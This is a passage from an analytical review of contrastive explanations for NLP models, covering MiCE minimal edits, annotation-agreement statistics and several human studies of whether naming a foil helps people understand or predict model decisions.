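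A biography leaves out nearly everything, so a search for relevant absences needs a way to generate candidates. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) generate them with a language model, which they train to fill gaps in a text given the label the text should have. To explain a prediction, they mask the words to which the classifier is most sensitive, give the language model the foil as the label, and generate 15 ways to fill the gaps. They use binary search to look for the smallest share of masked words that lets an edit change the prediction to the foil. If no candidate does so, the three best go on to another round.

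MiCE counts an edit as successful only if the classifier then outputs the foil, not a third class. With the second most likely label as the foil, it succeeded on all 5,000 film reviews in the test, changing about 17 per cent of the words; on 99 per cent of newsgroup posts, changing about 26 per cent; and on 92 per cent of reading-comprehension questions, changing about 33 per cent. When Ross and colleagues gave the language model no labels in training or editing, it still changed the prediction for 99 per cent of the reviews, but the edits were much larger, covering 37 per cent of the words instead of about 17.

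One review was full of praise and ended with the rating "7/10". Changing only the rating to "4/10" made the classifier call the review negative. Ross and colleagues then looked at the 902 reviews for which editing at most 5 per cent of the words had changed the classifier's decision. Ratings were among the words that these edits replaced unusually often, which suggests that the classifier sometimes relied on the number and ignored the text.

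An edit doesn't show how much of the change in prediction comes from the text it removes and how much from the text it adds. The classifier might still have predicted "positive" if "7/10" had only been deleted, in which case the new rating caused the change. Masking the old rating would settle this, so a score from masking can usefully supplement the edit.

The edits aren't strictly minimal either. Finding one took about 15 seconds for a review of 230 tokens, and checking whether part of the edit would have been enough would have taken too much computation. Ross and colleagues also compared 76 edits with ones that people had written to reverse the sentiment of the same reviews. The two sets of edits were similar in size, at 18 per cent of the words for MiCE and 15 per cent for people, but MiCE changed only 30 per cent of the original words that people had changed. People were trying to change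 the true sentiment rather than the classifier's output, which accounts for some of the difference. Ross and colleagues also take the difference as a sign that one text can have several informative edits.

### Many small causes

Any method that reports just one answer has a problem when several are valid. Suppose a biography contains eight dental terms, each of which adds 1 to the lead of "dentist" over "surgeon", and the lead is 4. Removing four terms produces a tie, so reversing the choice takes five. Any five will do, which gives 56 minimal sets. Reporting one of them suggests that the other three terms didn't matter, while reporting all of them gives the reader 56 lists. The scores are much easier to read here, because each term gets the same score, 0.029, and the reader can see at once that the terms are interchangeable.

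But 0.029 also looks negligible, although these terms are the whole reason for the choice. When the model is this confident, the change in the logit difference, which is 1 for each term, is a better measure of their importance. Readers still need the size of the minimal sets to see how many terms would have to be removed to change the choice.

A yes-or-no highlight can also hide how it was produced. Jacovi and Goldberg studied models that first select some words and then make a prediction from those words alone. They trained another classifier to predict a model's output from only the positions of the selected words. For one such model, this classifier was correct on 69 per cent of film reviews, against 50 per cent by chance. The positions therefore carried some information about the decision, although a reader would assume that the selected words were the evidence.

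The right form of answer depends partly on whether the question is about one decision or many. Someone contesting a single decision may need only one set of changes that would have reversed it, but an auditor looking for bias needs the scores. Suppose pronouns add 0.3 to the lead of "surgeon" over "nurse" in every man's biography. Removing them reverses the choice only where the lead was below 0.3. If the lead is always larger than that in the test set, a search for single factors that reverse the choice would never select the pronouns, even though the model uses them every time.

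## Do people explain and understand decisions by contrast?

Supporters of contrastive explanations often argue from how people think, but their argument combines three claims: that people explain by contrast without being prompted, that a model's contrastive explanations resemble human ones more closely than ordinary explanations do, and that contrastive explanations help people predict what a model will do or make better decisions with it. The first claim could be true without the third, since people who explain by contrast might still learn nothing from a contrastive heatmap.

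### Explaining without instructions to contrast

Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, ran a small pilot study of whether people explain by contrast without being asked to. Ten people answered 100 commonsense questions and explained their reasoning in their own words. Each question had two possible answers. For example, one question mentioned a bag of peanuts and raisins and asked which somebody ate when they wanted something sweeter. A contrastive explanation would be that peanuts are salty and raisins are sweet. Participants explicitly contrasted the two answers in 76 per cent of questions that involved filling a gap in a sentence, and in 64 per cent of questions about practical tasks.

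These figures are high, but participants had both answers in front of them, so someone who had just chosen raisins over peanuts already had a foil. The pilot shows that people use an alternative when the task supplies one, but not that they supply one themselves when they answer "Why a dentist?".

In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) used 15 short stories and 200 participants to study how people infer an unstated foil. One group read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives the questioner had in mind. Three other groups read the same stories and judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The foils people chose correlated most strongly with judgments of what could have happened instead (0.82), and less with judgments of closeness (0.62) or expectations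 before the event (0.58).

In one story, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than opening the window. Before anything happens, a reader may well expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader is more likely to wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

People seem to choose a foil by asking what could plausibly have happened instead, so methods that use the model's runner-up as the foil may not match their choice. Having a language model choose the foil doesn't fully solve this problem. GPT-5.2 picked the most common human foil in 10 of the 15 stories and Llama-3.1-70B in 12, while two smaller models did so in 6 and 5.

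But every option in this experiment was a contrastive reading of the question, so nobody could answer that the questioner had no alternative in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg also describe an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that comes closer to testing whether people contrast by default. In that experiment, people who explained why an item belonged to one category implicitly referred to another category.

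### Marking words with and without a foil

Eberle and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation on the same texts. They took 100 of their biographies from five medical occupations and had three people annotate each one in each condition. In one condition, annotators marked words to explain why the text described the person as, say, a surgeon, and in the other, why it described them as a surgeon rather than a physician. The researchers kept the words that a majority had marked.

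People marked an average of 4 words when the question had a foil, compared with 8 when it did not. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when the question had no foil. The contrastive view predicts this, because physicians also have medical degrees.

People nevertheless agreed fairly well across the two conditions about which words to mark. Eberle and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical selections and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between conditions ranged from 0.4 for physicians to 0.73 for dentists. People who had answered the same question agreed about as much. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain by contrast.

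Kappa can be fairly high even when a foil changes the answer a lot. Suppose a biography has 60 words, and people mark 8 of them without a foil and 4 of the same 8 with one. The two selections treat 56 of the 60 words alike, or 93.3 per cent, mostly because both leave 52 words unmarked. Chance alone would give 81.8 per cent, so

κ = (0.933 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818) = 0.63

Half of the explanation has gone, yet the score is well within the range that Eberle and colleagues found.

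The comparison with agreement within each condition is stronger evidence, since it suggests that the foil changed the selection no more than switching annotators did. The figures within each condition are averages over pairs of annotators. The comparison would be less convincing if the figure between conditions came from majority votes, which vary less than individual annotations and so tend to agree more.

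The instructions may also have made the conditions more alike. Annotators who weren't given a foil first read a list of all five occupations, and were told to choose words related to the given occupation and avoid generic ones. This is close to asking "Why a surgeon rather than one of the other four?", so they may have had an implicit foil. The two groups were also selected differently. Only the contrastive annotators had to pass a trial with five easy examples, and the researchers excluded people whose agreement with the others was below 0.5.

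None of this contradicts the pilot by Paranjape and colleagues. People writing a sentence can say that peanuts are salty and raisins are sweet, but when they mark words in a surgeon's biography, they can't mention what a physician's biography would have contained, so the comparison can only show up as a shorter selection. Eberle and colleagues add that the marked words show how people justify a label they have been given, which may differ from how they would have reached it.

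### Do models' contrastive explanations match human ones better?

Eberle and colleagues found that the model's explanations matched human annotations about equally well with and without a foil. The largest difference in kappa across all occupations together was 0.06. If contrastive explanations are closer to human ones, the model's contrastive scores should have matched the words people marked better, at least when the people also had a foil.

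This comparison used only three of the study's nine models, the middle-sized ones, and one of its three attribution methods, LRP. The models give every word a score, while people either mark a word or don't, so the researchers had to convert the scores into marks. If people had marked four words in a biography, the researchers kept only the model's four highest-scoring words.

This conversion hides the foil's clearest effect on people, which was that they chose fewer words. The scores of most models did not become more selective with a foil. For example, a foil-free explanation that spread its weight over eight words would be cut to four for comparison with a contrastive annotation, so it would not be penalized for including too many words.

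The cut also discards the ranking of the selected words and all the negative scores. The result would be the same if the model had relied on "surgery" far more than on the other three words, or if another word had counted strongly towards the foil.

The two explanations can agree equally well with people and still select different words. Suppose people mark *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. An explanation that selects *a*, *b*, *x* and *y* has the same kappa as one that selects *c*, *d*, *x* and *y*, although they share none of the words people marked. This could have happened with T5, whose two rankings had a correlation of only 0.48 in the middle-sized model.

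The sentiment datasets had only two labels, positive and negative, so they were almost bound to give the same result with and without a foil. Eberle and colleagues used 263 sentences from film reviews and 473 from another collection. After the cut, RoBERTa's contrastive and ordinary explanations had an agreement of about 0.99. Their agreement with human annotations was 0.46 on the first dataset and 0.41 on the second. These datasets therefore can't show whether contrast brings a model's explanations closer to human ones.

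Explanations that match the annotators' choices more closely wouldn't always be better, either. The annotators never marked words with grammatical gender, but the models sometimes relied on them. If a model used "she" to predict "nurse", a faithful explanation would include "she" and so agree less with the annotators.

### Do people find contrastive explanations helpful?

Paranjape and colleagues also asked people to rate explanations written by a language model. The model filled in templates such as "P is … while Q is …", using the two possible answers to a commonsense question. A second model then used the explanation to choose an answer. For comparison, the raters saw text from self-talk, an earlier method in which a model generates clarifying questions, such as what the properties of gold are, and answers to them.

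The table gives the percentage of explanations that raters judged to have each quality.

| Quality | Sentence gaps, self-talk | Sentence gaps, contrastive | Practical tasks, self-talk | Practical tasks, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 70.4 | 73.1 | 61.7 | 70.7 |
| Factually correct | 40.8 | 43.0 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| Helpful | 22.5 | 42.8 | 27.7 | 32.8 |

The contrastive explanations did better on all three, but only the difference in helpfulness for sentence gaps was large. Most explanations of either kind were not factually correct.

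The sample favoured the contrastive method because Paranjape and colleagues drew it from questions that the second model had answered correctly with a contrastive explanation and wrongly with no explanation. Self-talk also differs from a contrastive explanation in more than the absence of a foil, so the ratings can't isolate the effect of contrast. The raters knew the correct answer, so they could judge whether an explanation supported it, but the study didn't test whether the explanation would have helped them find it.

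Raters also saw each explanation with the two answers swapped, so that raisins were salty and peanuts sweet, and had to suppose that it was true. They said the swapped version made the other answer more likely in 67 per cent of cases for sentence gaps and 59 per cent for practical tasks. The comparison therefore usually determined which answer an explanation supported, even if its facts were often wrong.

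### Predicting what GPT-2 will write

Ratings show which explanations people like, but a prediction task tests whether an explanation tells them anything about the model. Yin and Neubig, who added foils to existing scoring methods, gave such a task to ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "herself" and "himself", and had to say which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability. In most conditions, colours showed whether each word in the sentence had raised or lowered the score being explained.

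Half of the 20 pairs of easily confused words came from grammar tests, and half were words that GPT-2 often mixed up, such as "son" and "brother". Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which gave 4,000 judgements in total. The model was right in half of the sentences, so always choosing the correct word would have scored 50 per cent.

| Explanation | Correct predictions (%) | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful (%) |
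|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 74.5 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient × input, no foil | 64.0 | 78.3 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Gradient × input, with foil | 65.6 | 79.0 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure, no foil | 63.1 | 79.0 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6 | 77.0 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Naming the foil raised accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points for gradient × input and 1.5 for erasure. The percentages are consistent with 800 judgements per condition, so the gains would be 13 and 12 more correct answers. For gradient × input, showing an explanation without a foil had a somewhat larger effect, raising accuracy by 2.6 points over showing no explanation.

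Yin and Neubig estimated the effect of contrast on accuracy at 1.5 percentage points, using a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. The p-value was 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance. The evidence is weaker if one pools the two methods and treats all the judgements as independent, because the standard error of the difference is then about 1.7 points, which is larger than the effect.

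The judgements weren't independent, though. A student saw the same kind of explanation for all 40 sentences of a word pair, so 800 judgements form only 20 blocks. If one method happened to get a few easier pairs or better students, its accuracy could easily shift by a point or two. The statistical model corrects for this, but only to a limited extent, because ten students provide little data.

The source of the gain is also unclear. In the table, contrast helped when GPT-2 was wrong, by 2.5 points for one method and 5 for the other, and made little difference or did harm when GPT-2 was right. The statistical model shows the opposite pattern, with a significant gain of 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and a non-significant loss of 1 point when it was wrong. The discrepancy matters because developers most need help predicting a model's mistakes.

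Adding a foil changed people's opinions of the explanations more than it changed their accuracy. With erasure, the share rated useful rose from 46.5 to 64.9 per cent, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 points.

### Could the colours give the answer away?

The students saw an explanation of the output they had to predict. Hase and Bansal had warned that some explanations can reveal the answer in this situation. Yin and Neubig thought the risk was smaller for coloured words, because a colour doesn't state the output.

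With gradient × input and erasure, swapping the fact and the foil reverses the sign of every contrastive score, so the colours depend on which word the model preferred. If the sentence begins with "Katherine can't help" and "Katherine" has the colour for raising the score, a reader who knows that Katherine is usually a woman's name can guess that GPT-2 preferred "herself". The name would have had the opposite colour if GPT-2 had preferred "himself" and everything else were the same. An explanation without a foil can give a similar clue, but it is harder to interpret because the scores also include evidence that the two words share.

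The students were still wrong about a third of the time, so they evidently didn't read the colours very well. But a few sentences with easily decoded colours could account for a gain of one or two points. A better test of whether people had learned how the model works would be to show them explanations for some sentences, then ask them to predict the output for new ones without explanations.

### A foil based on the user's likely mistake

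In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had 628 participants choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people, with an AI's help and then without it. Natalie, for example, is 62 and not very active, and she wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation lists all the reasons for pilates, including its intensity and the fact that people usually do it in groups. A contrastive explanation identifies resistance training as the exercise many people would choose and describes pilates as better for flexibility.

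The researchers predicted this foil from other laypeople's answers to similar questions, choosing the most likely answer that differed from the AI's suggestion. Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then five more alone. The table shows their accuracy on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

| Help during the middle questions | Accuracy afterwards |
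|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Suggestion with one-sided explanation | 0.39 |
| Contrast with a random foil | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 0.43 |
| Contrast with a predicted likely mistake | 0.47 |

People who had seen predicted foils did better than those who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was 0.08, or 0.4 of a question out of five.

The choice of foil seems to matter more than the presence of one, since a random foil did hardly any better than a one-sided explanation. But the difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), possibly because even a random exercise was often a reasonable choice. Surprisingly, using the participant's own choice as the foil was not significantly better than a one-sided explanation. These participants chose an exercise first and then read why the AI's suggestion was better.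 When they had chosen the same exercise as the AI, they got a one-sided explanation, so they saw fewer contrasts.

Contrastive explanations made no difference to participants' decisions while they had the AI's help. Accuracy was 0.56 with predicted foils and 0.58 with one-sided explanations, and both groups followed the AI 58 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Participants did learn more about exercise from the contrastive explanations, but Buçinca and colleagues measured this only immediately afterwards, in one task, with participants recruited online.

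The experiment also provides little evidence about explanations of neural networks. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 71 per cent of the time and used GPT-4 to turn the relevant differences between two exercises into sentences. A participant could learn that pilates is good for flexibility without learning how any model makes decisions. Yin and Neubig instead measured how well people could predict a model's output, regardless of the correct answer. Because the two studies measured different things, their results are compatible but not interchangeable.

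### Reliance and trust

Studies appear to conflict on whether contrast makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no such effect, but they cite a study of fact-checking in which showing people reasons why a claim might be true and reasons why it might be false did help. In fact-checking, if the model's verdict is wrong, the other verdict is right. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise task, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the foil was wrong too, and usually worse, so participants who weighed the two carefully would still have chosen the AI's suggestion.

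However, showing people both sides doesn't always help. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested a system that offers evidence for and against possible decisions, and found that it did not improve people's decisions and that participants engaged with the evidence only superficially. This is a reason to be cautious about any design that relies on people reading more carefully, though a list of pros and cons differs from an explanation of why a model chose one output over another.

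*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that people who saw counterfactual explanations of loan decisions understood the explanations less well than people who saw scores for individual features. But counterfactual explanations describe edits to the input, so this result doesn't count against naming a foil.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) is the closest recent test of the contrastive question. It studies software agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. Suppose such an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card contains six items, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. An explanation of why it fetched its own card rather than borrowing a colleague's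 contains only two of these items, that it had a card and that it preferred to use its own.

Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, and that these answers led to more trust, a stronger sense of understanding and more confidence that the system was correct. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than no explanation. Part of the advantage may therefore come from leaving things out, and a shorter explanation chosen without a foil might also have that part of the advantage.

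More trust isn't necessarily a benefit. In the exercise study, participants who felt more connected to the AI, a measure that included trust, were more accurate overall, but they also followed more of its wrong suggestions and did not learn more. Whether the extra confidence in Winikoff's study would help people depends on how often the agent is right and whether they can tell when it is wrong.
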